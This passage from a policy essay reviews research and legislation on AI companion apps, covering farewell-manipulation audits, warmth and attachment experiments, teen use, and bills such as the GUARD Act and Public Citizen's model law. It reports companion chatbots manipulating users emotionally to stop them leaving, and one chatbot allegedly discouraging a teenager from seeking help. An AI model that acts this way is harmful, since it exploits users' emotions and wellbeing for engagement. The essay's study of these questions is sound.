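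On the five commercial apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to farewells tried to keep the user from leaving. PolyBuzz had the highest rate at 59 percent, followed by Talkie at 57, Replika at 31, Character.AI at 26.5 and Chai at 13.5. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, which shows that a companion can let people leave. (The paper's abstract cites the 37 percent alongside 1,200 farewells, but that total includes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps is about 31 percent.) The audit can't show that the other companies planned the behavior. On three of the apps the researchers chose from popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will cling because the role calls for it.

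In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people stayed longer when an AI companion answered their goodbye with a manipulative message instead of a polite one. Each person had chatted with the companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. On average, they stayed for another 16 seconds after a polite farewell, 98 seconds after a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, and 42 seconds after "I exist solely for you", the line closest to what Hiner describes.

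Curiosity explained why the hint kept people longer. Anger led people to send more messages but did not explain why they stayed, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained either effect. Many people wrote back out of politeness, and in three-quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers coded, the person said again that they wanted to go. This fits well with Hiner's complaint that design keeps people online against their wishes. But people stayed less than a minute and a half longer, they had only just met the chatbot, and nobody measured whether their loneliness changed. Guilt might well work on someone who has had the same companion for a year. In another experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company that wants to keep its subscribers has some reason to drop the tactics.

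*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's human-like manner. The researchers altered the internal workings of one of Meta's open models to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to effusively warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers fixed the schedule, so there was no commercial reason to prolong a conversation.

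People still became more attached to the warm versions. They reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100), felt better understood and were keener to seek AI companionship. But they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, and only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting without liking, a pattern psychologists know from addiction research. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Warmth led to roughly one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version, and one for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional matters.

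After a month, though, the warm versions had made no difference to emotional or social health. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small harm, at least at that dose and compared with a colder chatbot. Participants who talked to the AI about their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, apparently because the political conversations did people good. Hiner can therefore say, without proving anything about a company's motives, that human-like design creates attachment, but he can't yet say that the attachment makes people lonelier.

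The effect of warmth is also awkward for Hiner's argument. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put people off. A companion that declares its love on the first day may therefore create less attachment than a pleasant general assistant. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that creates the most attachment.

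A company could make its AI companion too warm without meaning to. Developers commonly train models on users' ratings of single conversations, when warmth is most appealing, so the ratings overstate how much people will like it a month later.

### The missing teenagers

The 2025 Common Sense Media survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and more than half do so at least a few times a month. A third of the teenagers had used one for social interaction or relationships, which covers practicing conversation as well as friendship and romance. Most of them still spent more time with their friends than with AI. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a separate Pew Research Center survey, which found that about two-thirds use chatbots of any kind and three in ten use them daily, mostly ChatGPT.

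Those numbers show that the question matters, but they don't measure harm, and almost none of the experiments included anyone under 18. Kirk and colleagues studied adults, Zhang and colleagues' youngest participant was 18, and the participants in De Freitas's experiments averaged around 40. The closest to an exception is the texting trial, which studied first-year students.

Teenagers may be more vulnerable. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents learn to handle other people through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, which an agreeable chatbot spares them. She also cites research in which teenagers, especially those with poorer family and peer relationships, preferred a more relationship-like AI. In a British survey she describes, 35 percent of children, and half of vulnerable children, said talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend. These findings make Hiner's worry more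 plausible but don't measure the harm. Researchers could hardly assign fourteen-year-olds to use a romantic chatbot for a month, but they could probably pay teenagers who already use companions to stop for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults and ChatGPT. That would be more useful to this debate than another survey.

### Hiner's argument after the trials

Hiner's strongest claim is now that human-like design leads to attachment, because Kirk and colleagues produced that attachment experimentally. His claim that companions relieve loneliness only temporarily also holds up well. Some apps do play on emotions to keep people online, but the audit of goodbyes doesn't establish whether anyone intended this, and nobody has run a comparable test of the sales messages in the Replika complaint.

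It is still unclear whether companion users withdraw from other people and end up lonelier. The ChatGPT experiment makes such displacement plausible, and the year-long surveys are consistent with it, but no trial has shown it happening with companions. Hiner's claim that companions weaken people's ability to connect has less support, because these studies measured hours, contacts and feelings, and none directly tested whether people had become worse at dealing with one another.

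The research weakens Hiner's account of "love-bombing" as what keeps users attached, since extreme warmth and neediness did worse than milder approaches. It also weakens the idea that companions are a separate kind of product with their own kind of harm. If two weeks without an assistant for homework and email leaves adults a little less lonely, a law that covers only Replika and Character.AI would miss part of the problem he describes.

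## What Hiner wants the law to do, and the case against it

Hiner himself has commented only briefly on how the law should treat AI companions. The detailed proposals are in documents that YPA helped write or signed. Some would keep minors away from human-like chatbots, while others would change chatbots for everyone.

### A duty to the user

The earliest proposal appeared alongside the Replika complaint in January 2025. Chow reported that groups like YPA wanted Congress to regulate companions, and that this could include a fiduciary duty and safeguards against self-harm and suicide. (The wording is Chow's, not Hiner's.)

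A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in the interest of the person who relies on you, even when that costs you money. Lawyers owe one to their clients. If Luka owed one to Replika's users, it could hardly time its sales offers to their most intimate moments, and users could object without having to prove deception.

The duty would be hard to apply because someone has to decide what is in a user's interest. A client and a lawyer usually agree on the aim, such as winning a case. A widower who talks to Replika for two hours every evening may insist that it is good for him, and a court would have to decide whether he is right. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised an older objection in 2019, in reply to the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to make online companies "information fiduciaries". They argued that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when users stay online. Hiner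 could accept this, since he complains about the same conflict, but it means that the duty would either do little or force companies to find another way to make money.

North Carolina legislators have come closest to putting the idea into a bill. Senator Jim Burgin's March 2025 proposal would set up a licensing system for chatbots, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025). The bill also contains a "duty of loyalty", which ExcelinEd's *Safeguarding Students from AI Companions* (2026) describes as a duty to put users' safety and well-being first and prevent emotional dependence. In May 2026, Burgin filed a successor, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026).

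The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, considers the duty too sweeping. In *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), it favored clear disclosures, limits on virtual rewards for spending time online, and professional oversight of mental health chatbots instead. The objection has some force because Kirk and colleagues found that people became attached to a pleasant chatbot that had no commercial reason to keep them talking. A duty to prevent dependence could therefore apply to almost any pleasant chatbot.

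### The coalition's framework

In November 2025 YPA joined a coalition that ran from Public Citizen and Common Sense Media to the conservative groups American Compass and Family Policy Alliance. Its recommendations, as Axios reported them, were more specific:

- A feature counts as human-like if it might make someone think the chatbot has "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires".
- Only adults should have access to chatbots that build relationships with users or otherwise behave in a human-like way.
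- Companies offering such chatbots should use "reasonable" age verification.
- Therapeutic chatbots could be exempt if regulators treat them like medical devices or a doctor supervises their use.
- Harmed individuals should have a private right of action, and the FTC and state attorneys general should also enforce the law.

The exemption is narrow. It would not cover Replika, which is sold as a friend, unless Luka was willing to have it regulated as a treatment, even though some students in the Maples survey credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

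Public Citizen also drafted a bill for state legislators. *Regulating AI in the States* (Beller, 2025) says it did so in partnership with YPA. Public Citizen's *Model State Law* restricts three kinds of chatbot features. A chatbot may not represent itself to minors as having humanity, sentience, emotions or desires. It may not simulate a personal relationship, such as by posing as a friend, romantic partner or therapist. And it may not nudge the user to come back for emotional support or companionship.

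A minor or parent could sue for $100 to $750 per incident, or for actual damages if those were higher. Under the model law, unlike House Bill 644, any minor who has used a chatbot that breaks the rules can sue without proving harm.

### Applying the definition

Suppose a fifteen-year-old opens a companion app after a week away and the character writes, "I missed you. I was starting to worry." Missing someone and worrying are emotions, so the message meets the coalition's definition and the first part of Public Citizen's. It also meets the second part if the character is playing her boyfriend, and the third if the app sent the message as a notification to bring her back. The company could not offer her this chatbot at all, even if the rest of the conversation was harmless.

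Now suppose she asks a homework chatbot about fractions and it replies, "Nice work! You've got the hard part. Want to try another?" This should pass because, although the tone is friendly, the chatbot doesn't claim to have feelings or a bond with her, and it invites her to practice more, not to come back for companionship.

"I'm so proud of you" would be harder to classify. Taken literally, it reports an emotion, and the coalition asks only whether the behavior *could* lead a person to believe that the AI has emotions. A seven-year-old might well believe it. It would be easier to apply a test based on what a reasonable user of that age would believe. Still, the homework company could comply by deleting a few phrases, while the companion company would have to stop offering its companion.

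General assistants are the difficult case because a teenager may use ChatGPT for an essay and later confide in it. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that companies were trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules. YPA's side has the better design here, because a definition based on what a chatbot does is harder for companies to avoid than one based on how they market it.

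### Banning minors or changing the product

In April 2026, Hiner welcomed the federal GUARD Act, a ban on AI companions for minors. He praised its "strong protections", according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee.

ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill would keep young people from useful tools and take the decision from their parents. Its examples are companions that act as tutors, coaches or therapists and let a shy teenager practice conversation with little pressure. The objection about parents also applies to Public Citizen's model legislation, which lets parents sue but doesn't let them consent. The objection about useful tools is weaker against that legislation, because companies could offer minors a version without the restricted features.

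Gaia Bernstein answers the charge that this is a ban differently. In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) argues that such laws work like product recalls, which take an unsafe product off the market until the maker redesigns it and proves it safe. That describes Public Citizen's model fairly well. But a recalled car is still a car after it is fixed, while many companions would have nothing left to offer without the simulated relationship. Recalls also normally follow evidence of a defect, and researchers have not yet tested companions on teenagers in a way that could provide it.

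Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors regulation, suggests a milder approach in *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*. Young users would start on a version of the chatbot with fewer human-like cues. This fits the evidence better than a ban on companion apps alone, because it also covers the assistants that most teenagers use. But it might deprive lonely teenagers of some comfort, since in De Freitas's experiments the comfort came mostly from the chatbot's caring manner.

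Character.AI has already shown that a company can withdraw companions from minors. In October 2025, while facing lawsuits from bereaved families, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November, with a daily time limit until then. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* urged Character.AI's competitors to follow. Public Citizen recommends a gradual transition for existing users, because sudden changes to chatbots have triggered mental health crises in people who depended on them. This precaution is sensible, and it implies that a badly handled ban could hurt the children it is meant to protect.

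YPA has also endorsed the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law that covers users of every age. It would bar companies from using chats to target advertising, and would limit how they build profiles of users. Companies would also have to tell users at the start of a chat, every hour and whenever someone asks that they are talking to a chatbot. But like House Bill 644, it wouldn't stop a companion from telling users it loves them.

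### Age checks and privacy

A rule for minors works only if companies know which users are minors. House Bill 644 let users state their own age, and Hiner himself says teenagers get past Replika's safeguards, so his allies understandably now want stricter age checks. The drawback is that adults have to prove their age too.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has called the GUARD Act a surveillance mandate disguised as child safety. Nazzaro quoted other free speech and privacy groups objecting to "government ID or equivalent age verification for any American" who wants to use a chatbot. Hackers showed the risk in 2025 when they broke into a contractor's system and exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users of Discord, a chat service, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. A leak that linked people's names to their conversations with an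 AI girlfriend would be worse.

Public Citizen's model law reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Anyone who doesn't want to verify their age could use the version without human-like features, so nobody would need an identity card to get help with homework. The model law also limits companies to collecting only the data they need. Adults who want a companion would still have to identify themselves, and they may have the most to lose from a leak.

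Age checks also make mistakes, and determined teenagers will find ways around them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* describes verification as a starting point rather than a complete solution. Rules that applied to every user would avoid the privacy problem, as Tech Policy Press' *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* shows. But they would also restrict what adults may choose.

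### Free speech

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, has persuaded judges to block several state laws on minors' use of social media. Its free-speech argument also applies to chatbots. A company's chatbot produces words, users have a right to receive them, and a law that bars a chatbot from saying "I missed you" restricts words because of what they mean. Courts usually subject such laws to strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary.

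The evidence about loneliness would matter a lot under that test. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation but did not show that the games caused harm. The research on companions and teenagers is open to the same criticism.

Supporters of regulation have two replies. One relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography websites under a more lenient test. Lawrence argues in *Model Legislation* that courts could treat AI companions the same way. But the case concerned material that states may already keep from minors, and simulated friendship has never been in that category, so the decision helps to defend the age check more than the ban that the check would enforce.

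The other reply is that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

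The ruling helps Hiner less than his allies sometimes suggest. Conway left the question open, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning and other judges are free to disagree. A law against deceptive sales messages would be easier to defend in court than one against affection, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

### Who pays for an unforeseen reply

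Conway also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check would be a defect. It is less clear whether a character's declaration of love would count as a defect or as expression.

The People-First bill would settle much of this in the plaintiff's favor. It would classify chatbots as products and make companies liable for any injury they cause a user through a chatbot, even if they took all reasonable care. Winters and colleagues compare this to liability for a faulty airbag, but their text is stricter because it doesn't mention having to prove a defect, as a driver must. It also doesn't define "injury", so a court would have to decide whether loneliness counts.

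The industry's best objection came from Replika's founder, who said that nobody can foresee everything a chatbot will say. A defender of strict liability could answer that this unpredictability is a reason to impose it, because the company is in a better position than a fourteen-year-old to test the product, insure against the harm or withdraw it. But many people who confide in chatbots are already in distress, and some will come to harm whatever the chatbot says. If a company risks a lawsuit each time that happens, it may decide to have its chatbot give a hotline number and end the conversation whenever a user mentions sadness.

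The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, takes a middle position. It would classify AI systems as products (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025) and require developers to use reasonable care without specifying how (NCOSE, *AI LEAD Act*). The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), YPA's partner in the Replika complaint, endorsed the bill, but there is no public sign that Hiner or YPA did.

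Reasonable care seems the better standard for the harms Hiner describes. De Freitas and his colleagues needed only 200 short conversations per app to find out which companions discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye. A developer can't predict a particular sentence its companion will produce, but it can run a test like that, and a jury could fairly ask a developer that hadn't run one to explain why.

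Lawsuits against OpenAI may test these arguments on a general assistant. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged their son from seeking help before his suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Seven more lawsuits followed that November. A law limited to products sold as companions might not have applied in any of these cases.

### The bills and laws in December 2026

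The GUARD Act is the closest federal bill to the coalition's framework. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2026), the bill would also require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. As introduced, however, it left enforcement to the federal and state governments, with no private right of action.

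The Youth AI Privacy Act is closer to House Bill 644. It would ban advertising to minors through chatbots, restrict the use of their data for training and limit manipulative design. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute as modified again* (2026) warns that children would find it hard to recognize advertisements woven into a chatbot's answers. The committee approved the bill on August 5 but removed its private right of action, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). Neither bill would now give families the power to sue, which YPA has wanted since 2023.

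The House passed its own child safety package in June by a large margin, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. Several senators have called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and the two chambers have not yet agreed.

California has gone further than Congress, though not as far as YPA wanted. A state law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires AI companions to disclose that they aren't human and refer users in crisis to help. It covers the self-harm safeguards in Chow's account and lets injured users sue, but it still allows minors to use companions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companions that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. He said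 the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

Sparkle Rainey, YPA's communications director, attacked the veto in the Washington Examiner's *California fails to protect families from AI exploitation* (2025), accusing Newsom of putting technology companies ahead of families and saying the law he signed lacked real accountability. But Newsom had read the bill much as ITIF reads the GUARD Act, and the coalition did propose a ban for minors a few weeks later.

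Since then, New York has banned AI companions for minors on social media platforms, and Nebraska has passed a narrower law against extreme harms, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. Similar bills failed in Missouri and New Mexico.

YPA's links page also advertises a "Virginia Advocacy Win" without naming the measure. The measure may be the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), a bill on chatbots and minors that included civil penalties and a right for individuals to sue. If so, the win was progress through the legislature rather than a new law. President Trump's executive order against state AI regulation held up Virginia's AI bills, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026).

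Congress could override all of these state measures through federal preemption. In 2025, YPA signed a letter with Encode and many other groups opposing a moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate then removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. YPA also joined Common Sense Media and three other organizations in telling federal officials that national protections must not reduce the states' authority. In his December 2025 order, Trump told his advisers to leave child safety laws out of the preemption they proposed, but that didn't prevent the delay in Virginia.

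*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care generally requires a company to avoid careless harm, which is less than the loyalty a fiduciary owes. Hiner's side could lose the state laws it has spent three years working for and get a weaker version of its first proposal.
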